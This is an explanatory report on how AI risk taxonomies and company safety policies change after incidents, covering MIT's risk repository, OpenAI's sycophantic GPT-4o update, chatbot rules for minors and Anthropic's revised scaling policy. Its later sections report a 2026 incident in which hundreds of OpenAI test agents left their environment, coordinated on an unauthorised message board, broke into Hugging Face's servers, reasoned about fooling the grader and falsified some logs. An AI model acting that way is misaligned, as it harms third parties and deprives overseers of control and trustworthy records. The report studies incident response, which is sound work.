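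The repository includes only English-language documents that propose their own broad classification of AI risks. It excludes individual incident reports and studies of one industry or one kind of harm. A patients' group with a hundred well-documented chatbot injuries would have to turn them into a general taxonomy of AI risk before the repository could include its work.

The one new subdomain, added in April 2025, covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for example when they collude or when failures spread from one system to the next. Four months earlier, the team had called adding or removing categories a "stretch goal". The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* attributes the addition to recent research on how agents interact. The subdomain's definition mentions conflict and collusion, two of the three main failures in a taxonomy that the Cooperative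 AI Foundation's *New Report* announced. The shared terms suggest, but do not prove, that this taxonomy influenced MIT's wording. The support for the addition came from a small number of publications. Even in March 2026, only 7 per cent of the repository's 74 frameworks, about five documents, covered multi-agent risks.

Two of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 were built from incidents. These were Li and colleagues' taxonomy and a report by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, based on 135 incidents involving chatbots. The other seven included a British government discussion paper, a Chinese framework for managing risks from the most advanced models, and a study of AI in robots. Incidents therefore reached the repository only after researchers had turned them into taxonomies. These additions enlarged the database but did not change its categories, and the magazine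 editors' problem still has no subdomain of its own.

Comments have also shaped the taxonomy, mainly before its first release. MIT classifies risks by cause as well as by subject, and a draft of the causal taxonomy had a category called "actor". An expert reviewer objected that the name confused agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team renamed the category "entity". Since the release, outsiders have contributed mostly by recommending documents.

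In April 2026, MIT's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presented a website that shows published risks, recorded incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain of a risk taxonomy. A maintainer could use it to find subdomains with many incidents but little research. It is less useful for finding harms that the taxonomy lacks, because each incident appears under one domain even if it involves several, and incidents that fit no domain look the same as those that fit well.

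### Do experts' lists match recorded harms?

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with the harms in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The developers' risks came from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. Nearly 53,000 of those sections were the blank template, and about 1,465 more had nothing substantive. That left 9,668 cards with 37,401 mentions of risk, many of them copied between cards. Removing the repetition left 2,863 distinct risks.

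The language model GPT-4o extracted the developers' risks and sorted them into MIT's seven domains. It also sorted 869 incidents from the AIID. For researchers, the team used 967 risks from an early version of MIT's repository, with the labels that MIT's own staff had assigned. The comparison of shares counted every mention in the model cards, including the copies. In five of the domains, the shares were:

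| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' risks were in the other two domains. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 per cent of the risks, compared with 27 per cent of incidents, and system failures made up 37 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of incidents.

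Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence for researchers is thin. A taxonomy needs only one entry for voice-cloning scams, whether there have been ten or ten thousand, so the share of entries on a subject need not match its share of incidents. The gap between 17 and 22 per cent may also be partly due to the labelling. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MIT's repository, its labels matched the human labels 83 per cent of the time. The largest group of disagreements was 32 risks that GPT-4o had placed under malicious use and MIT had placed elsewhere. If GPT-4o was equally biased towards malicious use when it sorted the incidents, that could account for about three of the five percentage points. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements were not really errors because the domains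 overlap, but that overlap also makes a five-point gap hard to interpret.

Press bias further complicates the comparison, and Rao and colleagues account for it unevenly. They call researchers forward-looking for paying more attention to socioeconomic harm than the incident record would justify, because such harms develop slowly and journalists often miss them. But they call it a blind spot when researchers pay less attention to malicious use than the record would justify, even though both figures come from the same press coverage. If journalists were five times less likely to report a socioeconomic harm than any other kind, the true share of socioeconomic harms would be about 17 per cent instead of 4, almost the same as their share of researchers' risks. Nobody has measured the real difference in reporting rates.

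Li and colleagues' count of malicious use has the same weakness. They warn that the press may overreport deepfake impersonations, while people who use AI at work without permission have good reason to hide it.

The finding about developers is more robust. A model card describes one model, so leaving out an obvious misuse matters even if other cards mention it. One card for a video-generation model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces" but didn't mention what someone might do with them. Press bias alone could explain the gap between 4 and 22 per cent only if journalists were almost seven times as likely to report malicious use as other harms. That is possible, but the tens of thousands of blank risk sections suggest that many developers gave the matter little thought.

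### The cost of changing categories

When maintainers add a category to a taxonomy, it usually covers some events that they would previously have filed under older categories. Since April 2025, people classifying incidents with MIT's taxonomy have been able to file a failure caused by two interacting AI agents under multi-agent risks. Before then, they might have filed it under lack of robustness. Unless someone relabels the old records, a chart would show multi-agent failures beginning in 2025, even if they had happened earlier. The "control incident", a new category in US federal guidance, will create the same problem if older records list similar events under other names.

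Rao and colleagues sorted the same developers' risks under both DeepMind's taxonomy and MIT's. DeepMind's has no category for system failures, so GPT-4o put many of them under "representation and toxicity", which then held more than 62 per cent of all the risks. The nearest category in MIT's taxonomy held 44 per cent. Anyone who compared an old report that used DeepMind's taxonomy with a new one that used MIT's might think that developers had become much less worried about bias, even though the underlying risks were identical.

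Some changes to a list of risks are easier to undo than others. If maintainers split a category cleanly, an analyst can add the new categories together to recover the old total. A merger is harder to undo because new records lack the earlier detail. When maintainers redefine a category but keep its name, readers can miss the change, and old and new records can be compared only after relabelling.

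If maintainers keep several taxonomies at once, they can add a new one without losing the old labels, so a long-running data series can continue. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) originally sorted every record under its own scheme of security, ethics and performance. It now treats that scheme as one of several in a library, and other organisations can add theirs. The drawback is that two people can search the same records under different taxonomies and correctly reach different conclusions about which harms are most common.

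The AI Incident Database (AIID) also accepts taxonomies from outside groups, but has written rules to limit their number. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires that a new taxonomy not substantially duplicate an existing one and that its definitions be clear enough to settle disputes. The editors strongly prefer peer-reviewed taxonomies, and they favour groups that will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents. They also prefer taxonomies whose creators have already labelled the relevant older records, so that older and newer incidents can be compared. The policy has no rule about when an incident that fits badly should lead to a new category, so each taxonomy's creators decide.

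Relabelling thousands of old records by hand is slow, so Mylius built a tool that does it with a language model. The model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, first reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, and assigns categories from MIT's taxonomy. It then separately rates the severity of each harm, using only a structured description of the harms, because commentary in the original articles had led it to misclassify some harms. The tool also saves a short justification for every decision, so a person can find out why a label is wrong.

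In spot checks, about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Mylius therefore describes the trends as illustrative. The human ratings are also an uncertain benchmark, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's two experts showed little agreement on severity. The best figures for sorting by category come from Rao and colleagues, who reported 83 per cent agreement on MIT's repository and 84 per cent on a sample of 50 risks from model cards.

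Error rates like these do the most damage to new categories, which usually start small. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 old incidents belong in a new category. A model finds all ten but also puts 2 per cent of the other 990 there by mistake. The category now contains about 30 incidents, two-thirds of which do not belong there, even though the model sorted 98 per cent of the records correctly. A person could quickly read all 30, with the model's reasons, and remove the mistakes, but finding incidents that the model wrongly left out would mean searching the other 970. Changing models could also create another break unless someone reran the whole archive. Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, and a newer version may separate two categories differently.

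## How do companies change their safety policies after harm?

A new category in a risk taxonomy protects nobody until someone changes a product or the rules around it. After a harm, an AI company can make that change at four depths:

| Depth of change | Example | Who would normally decide |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing or patching a model | Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot | Engineers and product managers |
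| Adding a test to the release process | Checking every new version for flattery | The managers who approve launches |
| Rewriting usage rules | Barring under-18s from some kinds of chat | Senior executives, with policy and legal staff |
| Revising the safety framework | Changing when the company must stop developing a model | The chief executive and the board |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model becomes too dangerous. Deeper changes, such as revising this framework, can cover future products, but they are not always better for users. Withdrawing a harmful chatbot immediately protects the people who would have used it, while a company can rewrite its framework without changing any product.

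### What news reports show

The broadest survey of responses to AI incidents is *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, first published in March 2026. The researchers took 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each. A language model listed the actions that, according to each article, followed the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more, leaving 6,893 to classify.

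The researchers started from an MIT taxonomy that sorts 831 safety measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 types. Those frameworks describe what a careful organisation should do, so they leave out responses such as lawsuits and denials. The researchers added nine types of response, seven of them in four new categories: restrictions on a system or its use, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. The ranges below show the lowest and highest figures across the three databases. One record can contain several responses.

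| Response | Share of classified records |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action (new category) | 34–45% |
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting the incident | 29–42% |
| Restricting the system or its use (new category) | 20–25% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures (new category) | 13–16% |
| Training and support for people | 11–17% |
| Avoidance and denial (new category) | 3–4% |

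The most common new category mostly covers actions that courts and officials take against a company. Some of the investigations may also have been carried out by others, because the model that applied the labels was given only their names, without definitions, and could have labelled a police inquiry "incident investigation". Denial looks rare, but companies that stay silent seldom make the news. One of the 288 records labelled as denial concerned an executive who had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

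The survey provides the most information about withdrawals and lawsuits, which happen in public, and the least about new tests and internal policies. The 2,803 articles labelled as having no response also do not show that companies did nothing. The model gave the same label to articles that described no real incident, which may be why 35 per cent of the OECD's articles have that label but only 5 per cent of the AIID's do.

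The researchers do not claim to know whether any of the responses worked. They used the first article linked to each incident, which journalists often write before anyone could have measured a result. They also counted announced plans together with completed actions. A second language model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 87 per cent of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped a qualification or left out who was making the claim, which can make a company's promise look like something it has already done.

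A researcher who reads only one news article about a company's restriction on AI may not learn how briefly it lasted. After errors came to light in articles that the technology site CNET had written with AI, its parent company paused the practice, and in January 2023 CNET told staff that it would stop. By February, journalists had learned that CNET was preparing to use the tool again.

### The GPT-4o update

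OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is easier to follow, because the company published two accounts of it. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The dates come from the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

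- **24–25 April:** OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT's users.
- **27 April:** After two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.
- **28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
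- **2 May:** It published the detailed account.

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

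Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, had expert staff try the model, and tested it with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in its release process measured it, and the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company released the update because of the positive user data and later described this as "the wrong call".

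In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Even in the second account, OpenAI wrote that "we decided" to launch but did not identify who had the authority to overrule the testers or whether that had changed, which matters for a root-cause analysis.

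OpenAI was already adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

The new sycophancy test is the easiest of these to confirm. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies in a targeted test had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. OpenAI designed and ran that test. The result also cannot show whether OpenAI would have kept its more demanding promise to stop a launch over a bad score.

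OpenAI's rollback did not fix any faults that the earlier version of GPT-4o already had. That August, the company acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence.

### New rules for minors

In its May account, OpenAI had admitted that its research on emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, was not yet part of its release process. Over the next few months, lawsuits and news coverage drew attention to distressed and underage users. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, had faced similar pressure since 2024. The two companies' main changes were:

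| Date | Company | What had happened | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son in February | A reminder after an hour of chatting, and less sensitive content for minors |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Two Texas families sued | A separate model for teenagers |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI | Critics objected to how ChatGPT handled distressed users | Reminders to take breaks, and less direct advice on personal problems |
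| Late August 2025 | OpenAI | Parents sued over the death of their 16-year-old son in April | Plans for stronger protections for teenagers and easier access to emergency services |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | The lawsuit continued, and federal regulators opened an inquiry into companion chatbots | Parental controls |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | The lawsuit and the inquiry continued | Tests for emotional reliance as a standard part of its release process |
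| October 2025 | Character.AI | More families had sued, and regulators were asking questions | A ban on open-ended chat for under-18s |

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT behaved towards all users in early August, before any family had sued it over a death. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* cites an article that presented these changes as a response to broad criticism. At both companies, the measures aimed specifically at minors came after lawsuits. The emotional-reliance tests also came after lawsuits, although OpenAI had already identified the lack of such tests in May, when it was dealing with the sycophantic update.

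The same survey records that, after the first lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it had recruited more safety engineers and new leaders for its content policy and its trust and safety work. The company's own post from October 2024 dates those hires to the previous six months, after the boy's death but before his mother sued. The lawsuit may have prompted the company to publicise the hires, but it could have prompted the hiring only if the company had expected to be sued.

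### Why timing does not prove cause

The 16-year-old died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so that update could not have contributed to his death. Using dates to show what did cause something is much harder, because several pressures usually build at once.

Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors 20 months after the first boy's death and a year after the first lawsuit. In the two months before the ban, more families had sued, federal regulators had opened their inquiry, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Those may have been its real reasons, but a company being sued also has reason not to present a safety measure as a response to the plaintiffs. Any one of these pressures might have been enough, or the company might have acted only because they arrived together.

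Dated internal documents would be better evidence. If they showed that executives drafted the ban before the lawsuits, shelved it, and revived it the week regulators wrote to them, the regulators' letter would look decisive. Comparing the company with others could also help. If chatbot companies that had not been sued introduced similar bans in the same months, a shared cause such as the new law would be more likely.

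A company's reasons for changing a policy don't show whether the change protected anyone. A ban on minors, for example, depends on the company being able to tell who is a minor. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date stays on the service but is no longer counted as under 18, and one who moves to a competitor's chatbot is no longer counted at all. Both cases would make the ban look more successful than it was.

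### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Developers usually change their usage rules and release tests because something has gone wrong. Safety frameworks, which OpenAI also rewrote in 2026, mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened, so developers often revise them for other reasons, including how burdensome the old commitments would be to keep.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards for models that reached them. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment.

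Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its safety policy. First, the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Third, Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that described the highest standard of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

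Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company gave a blunter reason, "heightened competition", in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, but neither reason was an observed harm.

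Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against model theft by governments, for example, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. It would still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would also delay one if all its leading competitors can make such a case and Anthropic has not matched their precautions.

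The critics' main objection is that a promise to pause discouraged companies from proceeding without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, argue that breaking such a promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have sent a credible warning to governments. They do not expect the same effect when a company admits to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report but justifies releasing the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted.

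How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. From its second version onwards, the policy included a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, points to this kind of language but accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund hold Anthropic responsible for not correcting that impression. But they had always doubted that it would pause, and they are fairly positive about the new version because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. They also see a benefit in removing Anthropic's incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since under the old policy that declaration could have triggered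 a very expensive pause.

The collective action argument has a weakness regardless of Anthropic's motives. Every leading developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. It is therefore a much stronger argument for regulation than for any one company's decision not to pause. Williams and Freund similarly say that Anthropic has not lobbied for stricter rules as strongly as its own argument implies it should.

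Changing the framework requires more approval than withdrawing a model does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board then approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. No one outside Anthropic's own governance has to agree. Anthropic published further revisions in April and May 2026, and in one of them clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

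On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

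The delay may have been a response to public criticism. Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had publicised a statement accusing the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading the next day. But the training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided to delay it before the statement appeared. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and described it as a way of holding the company to a higher standard. Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if it judges that it has not made enough progress by January.

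## What did developers change after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI paused some of its training after a security incident, a few months before Anthropic delayed its next model. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

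OpenAI later published a timeline of what its staff saw and did. It shows that the company had several warnings before the attack, and that the people who could have acted on them did not have all the information.

### The warnings before the attack

The dates in this table come from the technical report and its accompanying summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

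| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had crashed a shared internal service and taken control of it | Responders took the service offline and blocked the known ways in, and testing resumed on 7 July |
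| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | The investigation turned up Hugging Face login details | Staff contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their cases |

Noticing, one of the loop's seven steps, went better than the outcome suggests. Staff or their monitoring tools picked up signs of trouble three times before the attack. They could have picked up more. OpenAI already had programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules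 after the Hugging Face breach*.

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the next response did not. OpenAI has not explained why reporting failed, and the remedy would depend on the cause. Perhaps the team that saw the first signs in May filed a report that nobody passed on, or perhaps it thought the behaviour too minor to mention.

Staff also classified the 5 July outage too narrowly, as a break-in to a piece of software. That description was accurate, and they responded quickly, telling the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But because they treated it as a software problem, the investigation focused on how the agents had got in and did not lead anyone in charge to ask why agents with separate tasks were working together. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. In Argyris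 and Schön's terms, the repair was single-loop learning, because it corrected the fault without changing the rules for running such tests.

An outside company learned of a software flaw within a day, while OpenAI's own leaders had not learned in six weeks that its agents were communicating. Security teams have long reported flaws to whoever makes the software. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it now says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of "safety" and "security".

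The decision on 27 June is harder to judge because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an alert during one may not have seemed alarming. OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its summary than in the technical report released the same day. It wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but used "could have" in the report.

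### The two inquiries

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it promised to investigate and share more details. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the pressure on OpenAI to release them sooner. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its account.

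OpenAI's investigators worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and produced a 37-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it less technical than Hugging Face's report and noted that it left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

The second inquiry came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's report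 did not give the number of agents, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

The two inquiries explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI emphasizes that agents were looking for the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the required answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning was mostly about the program that would mark the test, which they expected to reject answers obtained by cheating, and about how to fool it. OpenAI agrees that this expectation led many agents to continue, but adds that its version of the marking program did not check for cheating.

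This difference affects which remedy would work. Hiding the solutions better might have prevented the attack if the agents were looking for them, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Both inquiries also point to an earlier cause, that many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI says it is now training agents to stop when they cannot finish a task, which would help under either explanation.

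METR and Redwood took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Many transcripts were missing small parts, but the investigators estimate that the set captured a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Their access had limits, however:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.
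- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they point out, such as some details of how the main model was trained and used.
- They could not put questions to the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.
- They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

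The logs that a root-cause analysis depends on were not fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments in how to change the logs, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

The agreed scope also excluded how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. The late-May warning fell outside the dates it covered. Outsiders have therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but only OpenAI has given an account of what the staff knew and why nobody stopped the tests.

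### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and cut back its research systems' access to the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model involved. The longer-term changes came over the following months:

| Announced | Change | Cost or status |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | "Great cost", with no figure |
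| 18 August | A longer hold on the largest planned training run | Ended on 28 August |
| 18 August | Monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | About 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models |
| 18 August | Alerts within 30 minutes of the monitors picking up worrying activity | A target |
| 18 August | A rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework | No new version found in OpenAI's later safety announcements |
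| 26 August | Clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a test | Still in preparation when announced |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. She also cites outside experts who estimate that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has not published the total cost of the investigation, the pause and the new safeguards.

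OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the 20 per cent figure as a share of the inference being monitored, although The Next Web called it "a fifth of the machine". Inference is the work of running a model, as opposed to adjusting it during training. If inference took up 60 of every 100 units of computing power in a training run, monitoring it would add about 12 units, not 20. The extra computing power needed also varies widely between runs.

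Under its procedure, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour after the monitors detect the problem. On 11 July, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours.

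The second limit is probably the more important change. On 27 June staff received an alert, investigated it, correctly identified the message board, and let the test continue. A faster alert would not have changed that decision, but the new rule might have, because under it staff pause a test unless they can show that nothing is wrong. The rule depends on staff recognising that an alert is serious, though, and OpenAI was still writing its definitions of severity when it published the technical report.

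OpenAI continued to add measures in the autumn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document why a run is safe before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, which may be the shutdown tool it had promised in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out the company's safeguards from training to release. These include a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

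### Was the incident the reason?

OpenAI has given two different answers about whether the incident prompted its new safeguards. Forlini reports that on 18 August it told reporters the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, because of the abilities of Astra, its next major model. The earlier statement may have meant only that the incident was not the sole reason.

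OpenAI would have had to tighten its controls because of Astra even if no agent had reached Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards during development for a model at that level.

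OpenAI blocked the test and shut down the research model in July, before its announcement about Astra, so those steps were responses to the incident. It attributes another step, monitoring Astra whenever the model uses tools, to its 7 August findings about Astra. The two-week pause and the wider monitoring could be responses to the incident, the findings or both. OpenAI has not published the pause's start and end dates, which would help settle the question.

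### The framework and the team behind it

The current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it to cover safeguards during both training and release, and The Next Web reported that outside organisations would help with the revision. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version. Its *Safety* news page listed none between 7 October and 9 November, and on 1 September it still used the April 2025 definition of "Critical" to assess Astra. In its September document on training, OpenAI mentioned a framework in progress but did not say whether it would form part of the Preparedness Framework. It is not yet publicly known whether the revision will make the summer's measures lasting commitments.

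It is also unclear who is responsible for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI disputes the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle different dangers, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

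How OpenAI organises its safety work matters more than what it calls the arrangement. In May and June, different groups of staff each knew some of the facts, but nobody put them together. Constantin argues that no single team now has all the information. A head of safety who receives reports from every team could have it, and might be better placed to act than a separate team with no authority over the others. That would depend on staff reporting odd behaviour even when it doesn't clearly belong to anyone's subject, as was the case with the message board.

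### Similar incidents at other companies

Other disclosures soon followed OpenAI's. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems during testing.

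According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Anthropic said that after OpenAI's public disclosure, it discovered evidence of breaches by its own models. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to search its records, which would be a useful effect of sharing information, but Anthropic could have been reviewing its tests anyway. The run of announcements also does not show that such break-ins became more common that summer, because companies now had more reason to look for and report them.

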